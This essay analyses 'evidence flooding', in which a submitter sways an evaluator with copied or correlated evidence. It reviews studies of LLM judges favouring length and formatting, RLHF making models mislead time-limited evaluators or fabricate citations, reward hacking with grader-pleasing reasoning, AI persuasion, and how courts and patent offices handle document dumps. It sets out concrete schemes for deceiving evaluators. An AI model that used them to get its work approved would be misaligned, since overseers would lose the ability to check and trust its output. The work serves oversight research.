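A submitter that only wants approval can get it by repeating one weak signal. Suppose 99% of safe devices pass a bench test, but 90% of unsafe ones do too. A pass is then very weak evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio of 99/90, or 1.1. If the submitter turns one pass into 50 exhibits and the evaluator treats them as independent results, she multiplies even odds by 1.1 fifty times and reaches odds of about 117 to 1 that the device is safe. The correct odds are 1.1 to 1. Every exhibit is accurate, and the method works for the 90% of unsafe devices that pass the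 test.

Persuading the receiver of the opposite of the truth is harder. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with two equally likely states and a receiver who acts once she thinks one state is at least twice as likely as the other. With a single signal, the sender can fool her one third of the time. With copies of weaker signals, the sender can fool her more often, but never more than half the time, because a signal that favours one state has to appear more often when that state is true.

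To pass that limit, the sender mixes signals that disagree. Suppose it has ten signals, each right 60% of the time. When the device is safe, all ten point to "safe" in one third of cases. In the other two thirds, exactly four point to "safe" and six to "unsafe". Each signal is still right 60% of the time overall, since 1/3 + (2/3 × 4/10) = 6/10. But a receiver who believes the signals are independent cancels the four "safe" signals against four of the "unsafe" ones, leaving two "unsafe" signals. Each has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so she puts the odds that the device is unsafe at 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, which is enough for her to act. The sender does the reverse when the device is unsafe, so it fools her two thirds of the time.

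Checking the signals one by one would not expose this scheme, because each is exactly as reliable as the receiver believes. The way they occur together deceives the receiver. A receiver who knew the scheme could always tell whether the device is safe, because a six-to-four split in favour of "unsafe" occurs only when it is safe.

Levy and colleagues present their result as a worst case, in which the sender can commit in advance to any scheme and send any number of signals, and the receiver never suspects that they are correlated. An AI agent probably couldn't arrange its evidence as precisely as in the ten-signal example. Copying evidence is much easier, and an agent can do it without any plan by turning one test into a log, a chart, a table and a summary.

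### Do AI judges favour the side with more arguments?

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' work, so it matters whether the number of arguments can sway these judges, as it can sway people. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and some is hard to interpret.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), language models argued and decided 15 real legal disputes from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The researchers chose appeals with at least one dissenting judge, so that competent experts could reasonably disagree about the answer. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty judge models, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, then read the facts and one argument from each side and picked a winner.

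To study quantity, Suttle and Lillis had a model count the separate points in each submission. Fifteen of the 20 judges sided more often with the advocate that made more points, but for most of those fifteen the difference could easily have been chance. Eight of the 20 judges showed a statistically significant preference. Five favoured the side with more points (four versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and one of OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano), and three favoured the side with fewer (two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and one of OpenAI's GPT-5.1). None of these preferences was very strong. The side with more points won 59% of the time with the judge that favoured it most, and 43% of the time with the judge that favoured it least.

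The researchers did not assign the number of points, so these figures can't show that quantity caused the verdicts. The advocates also differed in skill. GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4o averaged almost the same number of points, 3.8 and 3.7, yet GPT-5.1 was generally the most persuasive advocate and GPT-4o the least. Depending on the judge, the strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63% to over 90% of the time, a much larger effect than that of quantity. Differences in skill could also make a judge seem to respond to the number of points when it didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most points, 4.3 on average, so a judge that simply preferred its writing would seem to favour more points. A judge that preferred the writing of Gemini 3 Pro, which made the fewest at 3.5, would seem to favour fewer.

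The number of points in each submission is also uncertain. When two research assistants counted the points in 50 submissions, their counts matched for only one submission, largely because one assistant divided the arguments more finely. Because every submission had the same 300-word limit, an advocate that made more points had fewer words for each. The study therefore bears on how judges respond when an advocate divides a fixed space among more arguments, but it does not test what happens when a submitter keeps adding pages.

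In another experiment, Suttle and Lillis put judges in a position closer to that of an evaluator who hears from only one side. Each judge decided a case from the facts alone, then saw the facts again with a single argument for the opposite result. One version of Qwen3 changed its answer 93% of the time, while one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 7% of the time. Some small models that had seemed hard to sway when they read both sides were among the easiest to sway with one. The researchers suspect that these models had seemed steady only because they could not tell a stronger argument from a weaker one, and so chose more or less at random.

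A cleaner test of volume would change the length of an answer but not its content. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), five models compared 50 pairs of answers in which one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding any facts. An unbiased judge should usually have called a tie. The paper's bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so a positive score means a preference for length.

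| Judge model | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

A judge might prefer longer answers only because it values completeness, so Soumik added 25 pairs that each compared a complete answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these pairs. Llama and the two Gemini models could therefore recognise missing content, but they also rewarded length that added nothing. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the complete answers without rewarding filler.

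Formatting had an even larger effect on most of the judges. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred the one with headings, bullet points and similar markup, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Those four chose the formatted answer between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human annotators who looked at 30 of these pairs chose it 57% of the time on average. A submission may therefore gain more from looking organised when a model judges it than when a person does.

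Soumik also tried several ways of correcting the judges, such as making them reason step by step or showing them the two answers in both orders. None consistently reduced the preference for length across the models. But the sample is small, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the expansions, so the results might differ with filler from another source. The five judges are also well behind the leading models of late 2026. Some preferred longer answers and others preferred shorter ones, so a developer would have to test a newer judge to learn its preference, if any.

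The expansions were padding rather than evidence flooding. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer when the extra text was empty, but such a judge might still give ten summaries of one study more weight than the study deserves. Testing for that would require files that vary the number of items while keeping the number of independent sources fixed, and neither Soumik nor Suttle and Lillis ran such a test.

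## Would an AI trained on human approval learn to flood?

Some judges favour volume, so an AI system trained on their verdicts might learn to supply it. The argument that it would rests on four premises:

1. The system's reward depends on a judge's verdict.
2. Extra material makes the judge more likely to accept work that is wrong.
3. The system can vary how much material it submits.
4. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned more reward.

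If all four hold, training will favour large files even if the system never plans to hide anything. The experiments described below support parts of this argument, but none tested all of it. A full test would require training a model on the verdicts of a judge who could check only some of its work, and then counting the evidence items it submitted.

### How a small advantage becomes a habit

Suppose that one in five medical devices is unsafe, and that the agent's report on an unsafe device always contains one wrong exhibit. By the earlier spot-check formula, a judge who opens five exhibits at random misses the wrong one half the time in a file of 10 and 97.5% of the time in a file of 200. If she approves every report in which she finds no fault, she approves 90% of the 10-exhibit reports and 99.5% of the 200-exhibit ones. The additional 9.5 percentage points are all approvals of unsafe devices.

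More generally, if q is the share of the agent's work that is wrong and F(n) is the false acceptance rate for files of n exhibits, the gain from moving from 10 exhibits to 200 is

q × [F(200) − F(10)].

An agent that is wrong 1% of the time would gain less than half a percentage point, so agents that make many mistakes have the strongest incentive to flood.

How far training exploits the advantage depends on how strongly it optimises for reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually maximise the model's average reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the original model. The best possible model under this rule multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If long reports earn Δ more reward than short ones,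 training multiplies the odds of a long report by e^(Δ/β).

Suppose the reward equals the chance of approval, so that Δ is 0.095, and the agent originally writes a long report one time in ten. With β at 0.05, training raises the share of long reports to 43%. With β at 0.02, the share reaches 93%, so a modest preference among judges can lead the model to write long reports almost every time.

Wang and colleagues trace such habits to the way a reward compresses many qualities into one number. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may therefore get the same score, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce. They list excessive length among the surface features that a model can amplify this way.

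### Where the argument can fail

The first premise fails when the reward comes from a reliable check rather than a judge's impression. In mathematics and programming, developers often reward answers that pass an automatic test, and adding exhibits doesn't change the result. But Wang and colleagues warn that such tests are narrow because they cover only the final answer, not how the model reached it. Developers could also use strict tests to reward a coding agent's program but rely on a judge's impression to reward its report about the program.

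An impatient evaluator would undermine the second premise. If she rejected one in ten of the 200-exhibit reports because she was tired of them, her approval rate for long reports would fall just below 90%, and short reports would have the higher rate.

The third premise fails if a fixed form limits the submission. It can also fail without any such rule, because training can only select among behaviors the model actually tries. If an agent always attaches ten exhibits, training can't reinforce attaching 200, even if that would have received a higher reward.

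Penalizing exhibits affects whether the fourth premise holds. If the developer subtracts just 0.0005 of reward for each exhibit, the penalty for the 190 extra exhibits cancels the reward they gain. An agent could also win approval by doing the job properly. If it learned to prevent every fault, approval of its ten-exhibit reports would rise to 100%, slightly more than flooding achieves. Which method the agent learns first depends on which is easier to learn. On tasks at the limit of its ability, attaching more exhibits is probably easier, and these are also the tasks where evaluators are least able to check its work by other means.

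### Answers that grow longer

Preference training can make answers longer, and this is its best-documented effect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which developers trained a model against a reward model that had learned from users' upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The trained model wrote lengthy answers of lower quality. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reviews several similar results. Reward models can learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text doesn't help. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, can also lengthen responses.

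One study they review comes close to showing false acceptance. Chiang and Lee (2024) gave models questions whose answers were already in the prompt, so no calculation was necessary. Models trained on human feedback calculated at length anyway, which sometimes introduced errors. When GPT-4 stood in for a reward model, it tended to prefer the long answer even if that answer was wrong and a competing short one was right.

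To measure excess length, Borisov and colleagues wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short answer, such as a request for the capital of Australia. They counted the characters each of 76 models produced beyond a minimal answer. The typical excess varied by a factor of about ten between models, so excess length isn't inevitable. But the benchmark compares finished models, so it doesn't measure how much of the excess came from training on approval. Uncertainty may explain some of it. Borisov and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that models tend to write more when they are unsure, and that their wordier answers are often less accurate.

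A long answer does not necessarily flood the reader, who can take in a rambling answer about Australia's capital in a few seconds. But the finding shows that the last two premises can both be true, because models vary in how much they write and training on preferences can increase the amount.

### Answers that cite more sources

Citations are closer to evidence items than words are, because each one is a separate piece of support that a judge can check. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports citation counts at successive stages of training for three families of openly available models. Each version answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine under four prompts. The table shows the average number of citations per answer.

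| Model family | Before post-training | After imitating example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.26 | 0.89 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 0.09 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 1.31 |

Preference training added about half a citation per answer in every model family. The last stage, which used automatically checkable rewards in the two Tülu families, added almost nothing. We would expect this pattern if the argument is right, but imitation accounted for slightly more of the rise than preference training did. A model that copies well-referenced examples will cite more regardless of what judges prefer.

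Many of the citations were fake. For questions about real but little-known works, Naboulsi estimates that the chance of an answer containing at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% in the final versions. Most of that increase had also appeared by the end of the imitation stage. Across the post-trained versions, an instruction to cite at least two sources raised the estimated fabrication rate from 34% to 74%, while an instruction to write a longer answer, with no mention of sources, raised it only to about 45%.

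Naboulsi also built a simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations, such as how many there were and whether the authors' names looked plausible, and not whether the cited works existed. On the OLMo family, which was not used in its training, it scored the final version's answer higher than the original model's in 86% of pairs. It was rewarding the number of citations, since 856 of the 904 pairs in which both answers had the same number were ties.

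The scoring model shows what a careless reward would favour, but nobody used it to train the models in the study. Naboulsi concludes that ordinary instruction-following could explain the results, and that ruling this out would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. The number of references is also far smaller than in flooding. Any evaluator can look up one or two references, so fake ones would deceive only an evaluator who didn't check them.

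### Learning to convince evaluators who are short of time

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval can make a model better at convincing people without making it more correct. In the first of two tasks, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems. Ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked, and could write and run their own tests.

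The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgements on the same kind of task, and the other learned from a public website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests. To measure false acceptance, they looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

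| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Laziness does not explain the evaluators' extra mistakes. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

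The trained models had become better at producing support that passed a quick check. One model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions and a more tangled structure. Evaluators who couldn't follow it had to rely on their own few tests, which the faulty programs often passed. The code used up the evaluators' time because it was hard to read, even though they had no more items to read. Wen and colleagues did not report how many evidence items each argument contained, so their results support the claim that training can raise false acceptance but provide little evidence about volume.

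Later work has weakened even that claim. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that the question-answering model had seen only the start of each passage during training. In their check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the passage. Neither model could usually tell which answer was right, so training could improve little except how convincing the answers sounded.

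Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full passage, a newer base model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they shortened the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall during training as it had in their replication of the original experiment. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the work with human evaluators. They report that Wen and colleagues regarded the missing information as a deliberate part of the design, because real judges often lack information too.

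The critique concerns why the model learned to win approval for more wrong answers, not whether it did. Its explanation fits the point about competing strategies. Training improved the work when the model had the information it needed to get the answer right, and improved only the persuasion when it didn't. If flooding follows the same rule, developers should expect it mainly on tasks where the agent can't reliably succeed, or where success and failure earn the same reward. In their own control experiment, Wen and colleagues similarly found that models trained on true correctness misled people far less often when the models were wrong.

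Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' reactions. They question how often the incentive takes effect when paid annotators give the feedback.

### Persuasion through sheer numbers of claims

The clearest evidence that a large number of claims can change minds comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation. The researchers also used AI and professional fact-checkers to count and check 466,769 factual claims the models made.

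Each model followed one of eight persuasion strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Strategies that produced more checkable claims per conversation tended to persuade more (a correlation of 0.76), although with only eight strategies the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion.

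Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate, compared with fewer than ten claims and 78% under the other strategies. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, models averaged 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across the whole study. That works out to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, against about one in the average conversation.

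The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making so many claims.

One part of the study resembles the optimization argument. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift a listener's opinion. At every turn, it picked the reply with the largest predicted shift from at least 12 candidates. When the researchers applied this method to open models they had tuned, persuasion rose by 2.3 points. The models also made 1.15 more claims per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. Selecting for opinion change therefore increased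 the number of claims, even though the reward model did not target it.

The effect was smaller for commercial models, which gained 0.8 points of persuasion and 0.32 claims in the third experiment, and the increase in claims could have been chance. The researchers suggest that these models give more consistent replies, leaving the reward model less to choose between. This limits the third premise, because selection needs variation to work. The method also chose among replies during the conversation without changing the underlying model, so it shows what approval-based selection favours, not what a model learns from it.

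A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters in text conversations about UK policy. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took around 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Even after extra coaching, the debaters moved opinion by 4.1 points less than the AI. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the estimated difference fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

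That comparison is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the researchers changed length and speed together, so it does not separate the effect of saying more from the effect of replying faster. The coaching result is weaker evidence about the number of claims alone. Coached debaters made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation than before, and their persuasiveness did not clearly improve. But at the earlier study's rate of 0.3 points per claim, the expected gain was only about half a point, too small for this experiment to detect.

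Deceiving an evaluator differs from persuading voters. Participants in these studies gave opinions on issues such as tax and immigration, where there is often no correct answer, and nobody had asked them to check the AI's claims. An evaluator has to decide whether a particular piece of work is right, and a few checks would probably expose a submitter with this accuracy record. If six of 22 claims were wrong and she checked five, she would find at least one error 83% of the time. Such checks would be much less effective against the medical-device file, because its exhibits are accurate. In the follow-up study, the AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller among participants who were relatively well informed about an issue (5.4 points) than among those who were less informed (7.0 points).

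### Models that reason about their graders

In the studies above, selection could have worked without any model reasoning about its judge, but another 2026 experiment suggests that training can also produce such reasoning. Qi and colleagues, whose work Naboulsi describes, used reinforcement learning to train a model in 80 environments that they knew it could exploit. In 27% of episodes, they flagged reasoning in which the model tried to please the grader. The model still scored about as well as the version they had started from on many of their standard alignment evaluations.

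A model that reasons about what its grader wants is closer to planned flooding than one that has only picked up a habit of writing more. But Qi and colleagues chose the environments because they were easy to exploit, so the 27% figure is weak evidence about ordinary training. A model can also please a grader in many ways, such as agreeing with her or matching a format she likes, and Naboulsi does not mention any attempt to overwhelm a grader with evidence.

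## What have courts and patent offices done about document dumps?

Courts had to deal with document dumps long before AI agents could produce them. In US civil lawsuits, dumps happen during discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A company that withholds an email damaging to its case risks severe penalties, but it can hand the email over among 40,000 other pages and hope that nobody finds it.

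### A rule against disorder

Rule 34(b)(2)(E) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the company either produce documents as it keeps them in the usual course of business or organise and label them to match the categories in the request. If the request doesn't specify a format for electronic records, the company must supply them in the form in which it ordinarily keeps them or in another reasonably usable form. The rule does not limit the number of pages.

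*Venture Corporation Ltd. v. James P. Barrett* (Grewal, 2014) shows how a judge applies the rule. Two related companies sued Barrett over the ownership of three patents, and he asked them for documents. They sent about 41,000 pages by flash drive and email, in folders with no index and nothing to show whose files they were. The companies claimed Barrett had agreed to this by telephone, which he denied.

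Grewal, the magistrate judge, ruled that the companies had taken neither option, because they had not labelled the documents and offered no evidence that they normally kept them in such folders. A party that chooses the usual-course option has to prove it with more than its own assurance. Ideally it should explain whose files each document came from, whether the original was on paper or digital, and how the filing system worked. Grewal gave the companies 21 days to label every document or supply this kind of information. They also had to add searchable text and metadata, such as each file's author and date. But he refused to make them pay Barrett's legal costs, partly because Barrett had wrongly insisted that labelling was always compulsory.

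If a similar rule covered the medical-device report, the evaluator would receive either an index or the agent's original folders, and either could lead her to the shut-off log on her first check. But she would still have all 200 exhibits, so the rule would help much less if 20 of them looked like the decisive log.

Some parties leave even more of the work to the recipient. In *Flynn v. Love* (2023), as summarised by the law firm Sidley, a plaintiff without a lawyer offered the defendants access to 30 boxes of documents in a storage shed, without saying where the shed was. The judge told him to find the documents that answered the defendants' requests and label them. He then sent files that often combined many documents, including one file of over 2,625 pages. The judge repeated her order, made him pay the defendants' legal fees for the motion, and warned that further failures could end his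 case.

Slaw's *Data Dumps*, a column on electronic discovery, describes a 2009 case in which the Securities and Exchange Commission gave a defendant 1.7 million records (10.6 million pages) and suggested that the defendant search them. The court called this an undue hardship and ordered the agency to do its share of the work. In a 2010 case, nearly 30% of the documents one company produced were irrelevant, including car manuals and personal photographs. The company also mistakenly handed over thousands of confidential messages with its lawyers. The judge found its review so careless that it lost the right to keep those messages confidential, and some of them helped the other side. The column adds that a software fault may have caused part of the problem.

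Ordering a party to sort its documents is a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose sorting costs $50,000 and courts order it after half of all dumps. A party that dumps its documents then expects to pay $25,000, while one that sorts them at the outset pays $50,000. To make the two equal, a court would have to add a $50,000 penalty each time it ordered sorting, and more if dumping might also hide a damaging document. The legal fees for one motion, as in *Flynn v. Love*, could easily be less than that.

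### How many irrelevant documents are too many?

A well-organised production can still consist mostly of documents that nobody needs. *The State of Document Dumping in BC after Acciona* (Nguyen, July 2026) analyses a 2025 British Columbia decision about this problem. Acciona, a contractor, and Greater Vancouver's sewerage district were disputing a construction project. Both sides used software that learns from human reviewers' decisions to predict which documents are relevant. The district's software kept learning throughout the review, while Acciona's, an older kind, worked from a preset group of decisions.

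The district narrowed about 8 million documents to 224,367. Acciona started with about 16 million and produced 3,903,780. The district reviewed those and found that only 1,714,099 were unique. It asked the court to make Acciona remove the duplicates and irrelevant documents.

One question was whether the software's precision rate should decide the matter. Precision is the share of the documents produced that are relevant:

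precision = relevant documents produced / all documents produced.

A party can usually raise precision by making the software stricter, but the software will then miss more of the relevant documents. Suppose a company holds 1,000 relevant documents. At a lenient setting, the software finds 900 of them along with 2,100 irrelevant ones, for a precision of 30%. At a strict setting, it finds 600 along with 200 irrelevant ones. Precision rises to 75%, but the company leaves out 400 relevant documents instead of 100.

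Justice Elwood treated precision as only one factor in judging a production. He considered the industry's standards for it vague and untested, and worried that demanding high precision could cost more than it was worth and lead parties to exclude relevant documents. He also found no benchmark for how many irrelevant documents make a dump. A production must be "meaningful, reliable, and complete" and proportionate to the case, but it need not be perfect. Acciona had followed a method both sides agreed on, and the district hadn't shown that redoing the work was proportionate. The court dismissed the request and asked the parties to look together for other ways to reduce the number of irrelevant documents.

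Nguyen compares *Acciona* with eight other British Columbia decisions in which one side alleged a document dump. Courts accepted or supported the accusation in six. The table shows five of the eight alongside *Acciona*, with two related decisions in *Nijjar v Nijjar* sharing a row.

| Case | What the party supplied | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| *Larkin v Johnson* | Several hundred pages, late in an appeal | Called it a dump and rejected the pages as new evidence |
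| *Nijjar v Nijjar* | 33,297 mostly irrelevant documents | Called it a dump and later drew conclusions against the party, citing other misconduct too |
| *5277095 Manitoba v Morrison Creek* | A list of folder titles | Rejected the list and struck out the defence, citing a pattern of delay |
| *Yen v Ghahramani* | Hundreds of thousands of documents | Found no dump, because the company had selected them carefully |
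| *Acciona* | 3,903,780 documents | Found no breach of the rules |

The courts paid more attention to how a party had chosen its documents and whether it seemed to be acting in good faith than to how much it produced. Several hundred pages counted as a dump, while almost four million documents did not. In *Acciona*, the court used an Ontario definition of a dump as an abusive practice meant to inflict cost and confusion. Nguyen thinks it is still unclear whether good faith can excuse a deficient production, or whether bad faith is enough to prove a dump.

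This approach is fair to a party that has made an honest effort, but it does little for the recipient, who still has just as many documents to read. An evaluator given an honest but overlong report on an unsafe medical device would have the same problem, because the agent's good faith would not help them find the shut-off log.

### Favourable evidence in a vast open file

A dump can do more harm in a criminal case because the defendant may go to prison. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision, US prosecutors may not withhold material evidence that favours the defendant. Some prosecutors comply by opening their entire file to the defence. According to Slaw, defence lawyers often complain that this buries the favourable evidence.

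Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron, argued that prosecutors' open file could be so large that it amounted to withholding evidence. In *United States v. Causey*, a 2005 ruling in his prosecution, the defendants said they would have to review over 80 million pages. One lawyer reading a page a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 667 years. When Skilling appealed against his conviction, the court put the file at several hundred million pages. He complained that prosecutors had not directed him to a single favourable document in it.

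In 2009, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit rejected his argument. Prosecutors generally have no duty to point out favourable evidence in a larger body of material, and these prosecutors had done more than hand over the pages. They had provided a searchable electronic file, picked out documents that seemed important to their own case or potentially useful to Skilling's, made indexes, and given him access to databases from earlier Enron lawsuits. The court also reasoned that the prosecutors were no better placed than Skilling to find favourable evidence in the file.

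The judges left open the possibility that a vast file could violate *Brady* in another case. They said prosecutors may not hide favourable evidence they know about in a huge file and hope the defendant never finds it. Padding the file with pointless material to frustrate the defence, or making it too difficult to use, might also be a serious problem. The court described all of this as bad faith and found no evidence of it in Skilling's case.

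The reasoning about equal access applies poorly to AI agents. Enron's employees had created most of the documents, so neither side began with a guide to which ones mattered. An agent that ran the tests on a medical device produced the evidence itself, so it can usually identify the shut-off log as decisive more easily than the evaluator can. Evaluators could reasonably expect more guidance from the agent than the court expected from the prosecutors.

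The court's examples of bad faith also depend heavily on what the prosecutors knew and wanted. Under a similar test, an agent would be acting in bad faith if it planned for the evaluator to miss the log, but not if it attached 200 exhibits out of habit, even though either act could get the same unsafe device approved.

### Charging patent applicants for long lists

A patent examiner's position is closer to an AI evaluator's. She decides whether an invention qualifies for a patent, has limited hours for each application, and usually hears only from the applicant. US applicants must disclose any information they know of that is material to her decision, including earlier patents and articles that count against them. They list these items in an information disclosure statement, which can be any length.

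The duty to disclose encourages patent applicants to submit long lists. A court can refuse to enforce a patent if the applicant deliberately withheld something important, but listing too much has traditionally carried little risk. An applicant could also hide the one article that defeats its claim among hundreds of harmless ones, though an applicant who was only being cautious could submit the same list.

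The US Patent and Trademark Office's rule *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) reports that about 77% of applications list fewer than 25 items, while a few list thousands or even tens of thousands. The office found that many long lists include items that are clearly irrelevant, marginally relevant or repetitive. It gives examiners about 80,000 extra hours a year to consider large submissions, at a cost of $10 million. Other patent holders pay most of this through the fees that keep their patents in force.

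In 2006, the office proposed that applicants who listed more than 20 items in a statement should explain why the items were relevant. It did not adopt the proposal and gave examiners more time instead. Since January 2025, it has charged applicants according to the total number of items they supply:

| Items supplied | Total fee | Share of applications before the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or fewer | None | 87% |
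| 51 to 100 | $200 | 5% |
| 101 to 200 | $500 | 4% |
| More than 200 | $800 | 4% |

The office gives two reasons for the fee. Applicants who file long lists should bear more of the cost of reading them, and some may remove irrelevant or repetitive items to avoid paying. Examiners could then concentrate on the items that matter.

Applicants can't avoid the fee by splitting a list across several statements, because the count covers every statement in the application. An item listed twice normally counts twice. The count restarts at zero in a continuing application (a later application that builds on an earlier one), and the examiner will still consider the items from the earlier application. But a new application costs $2,000 in standard filing, search and examination fees, so filing one just to save a few hundred dollars would lose money.

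The fee's main weakness is that it stops rising at 200 items. By the office's figures, extra examination time costs $125 an hour, so $800 covers 6.4 hours. That gives an examiner almost two minutes per item for 201 items, but only about two seconds per item for 10,000. The applicants who impose the greatest burden therefore pay the least per item, and past 200 items they have no financial reason to stop.

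The USPTO charges extra for applications with many claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent would cover. At standard rates, each claim after the twentieth costs $200, and each independent claim (one that does not build on another) after the third costs $600. The fees for an application with 59 claims beyond the first 20 would be at least $11,800. The USPTO says several increases in these fees have greatly reduced excess claims since the early 2000s. In 2023, 83% of applications had no excess claims.

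This is some evidence that charging for each item changes behaviour, but it comes from the office that sets the fees, and other changes in patent practice may have contributed. The share of applications with excess claims has also been steady for about a decade. A charge per claim can encourage applicants to split their claims across several applications. Ten excess claims at $200 each cost the same as a second application, so an applicant with many more than ten may find it cheaper to file a second one.

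Patent lawyers have pointed out drawbacks to the fee on long lists. National Law Review includes it among new fees that "will complicate examination". Mondaq's *Upcoming Fee Adjustment Affects All Information Disclosure Statements* explains that applicants must now state in writing whether they owe the fee, even if they list only one item. If they forget, the examiner will not consider the list. The law firm Finnegan notes that small applicants get no discount on this fee, although they do on most patent fees. The patent office expected the effect on them to be limited because they accounted for a quarter of the applications that would have incurred the fee in 2022.

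### When regulators must consider everything

Some officials can't charge for large submissions or refuse to read them. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this affects US regulators, particularly the Environmental Protection Agency. Wagner defines "information capture" as using excessive information to gain control over a regulatory decision.

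When an agency proposes a rule, such as a limit on pollution, the law requires it to consider all the comments it receives. A court may overturn the rule if the agency doesn't adequately address a significant comment. Companies that may want to challenge the rule later therefore have a reason to raise every point they can, and the agency has a reason to answer at length. Commenters don't pay for the time agency staff spend reading their comments.

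As the record grows, environmental and consumer groups with little money find it harder to keep up, and some drop out. The agency loses the opponents who would have exposed weak arguments and pointed out what mattered, and is left with a one-sided record and the threat of a lawsuit from the remaining side. A company can win by wearing its opponents down, without convincing anyone. Wagner argues that this can happen even when nobody is trying to manipulate the process and when officials are determined to resist. Traditional theories of regulatory capture, by contrast, usually involve officials whom an industry has won over with benefits such as a promised job.

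She traces the problem to "filter failure", the absence of rules that make people process information before submitting it. Appeal courts have such rules, which limit the length, margins and font size of written arguments. In trials, Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if problems such as wasted time or needless repetition substantially outweigh its value. Rule 403 addresses evidence flooding more directly than Rule 34 does, because it applies even when the material is relevant and well organised. Under a similar rule, the medical-device evaluator could refuse a fortieth chart of the same bench test without having to show that the chart was wrong or that the agent had acted in bad faith.

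One of Wagner's proposed reforms would change how courts review regulations. If groups with different interests had all participated actively, judges would largely defer to the agency. If one side had dominated, judges would examine the regulation closely when an excluded group challenged it, but would apply a strong presumption against a challenge from the dominant side. Companies that wanted to be able to credibly threaten a lawsuit would then have a reason to keep their opponents involved, and less reason to overwhelm them with paper.

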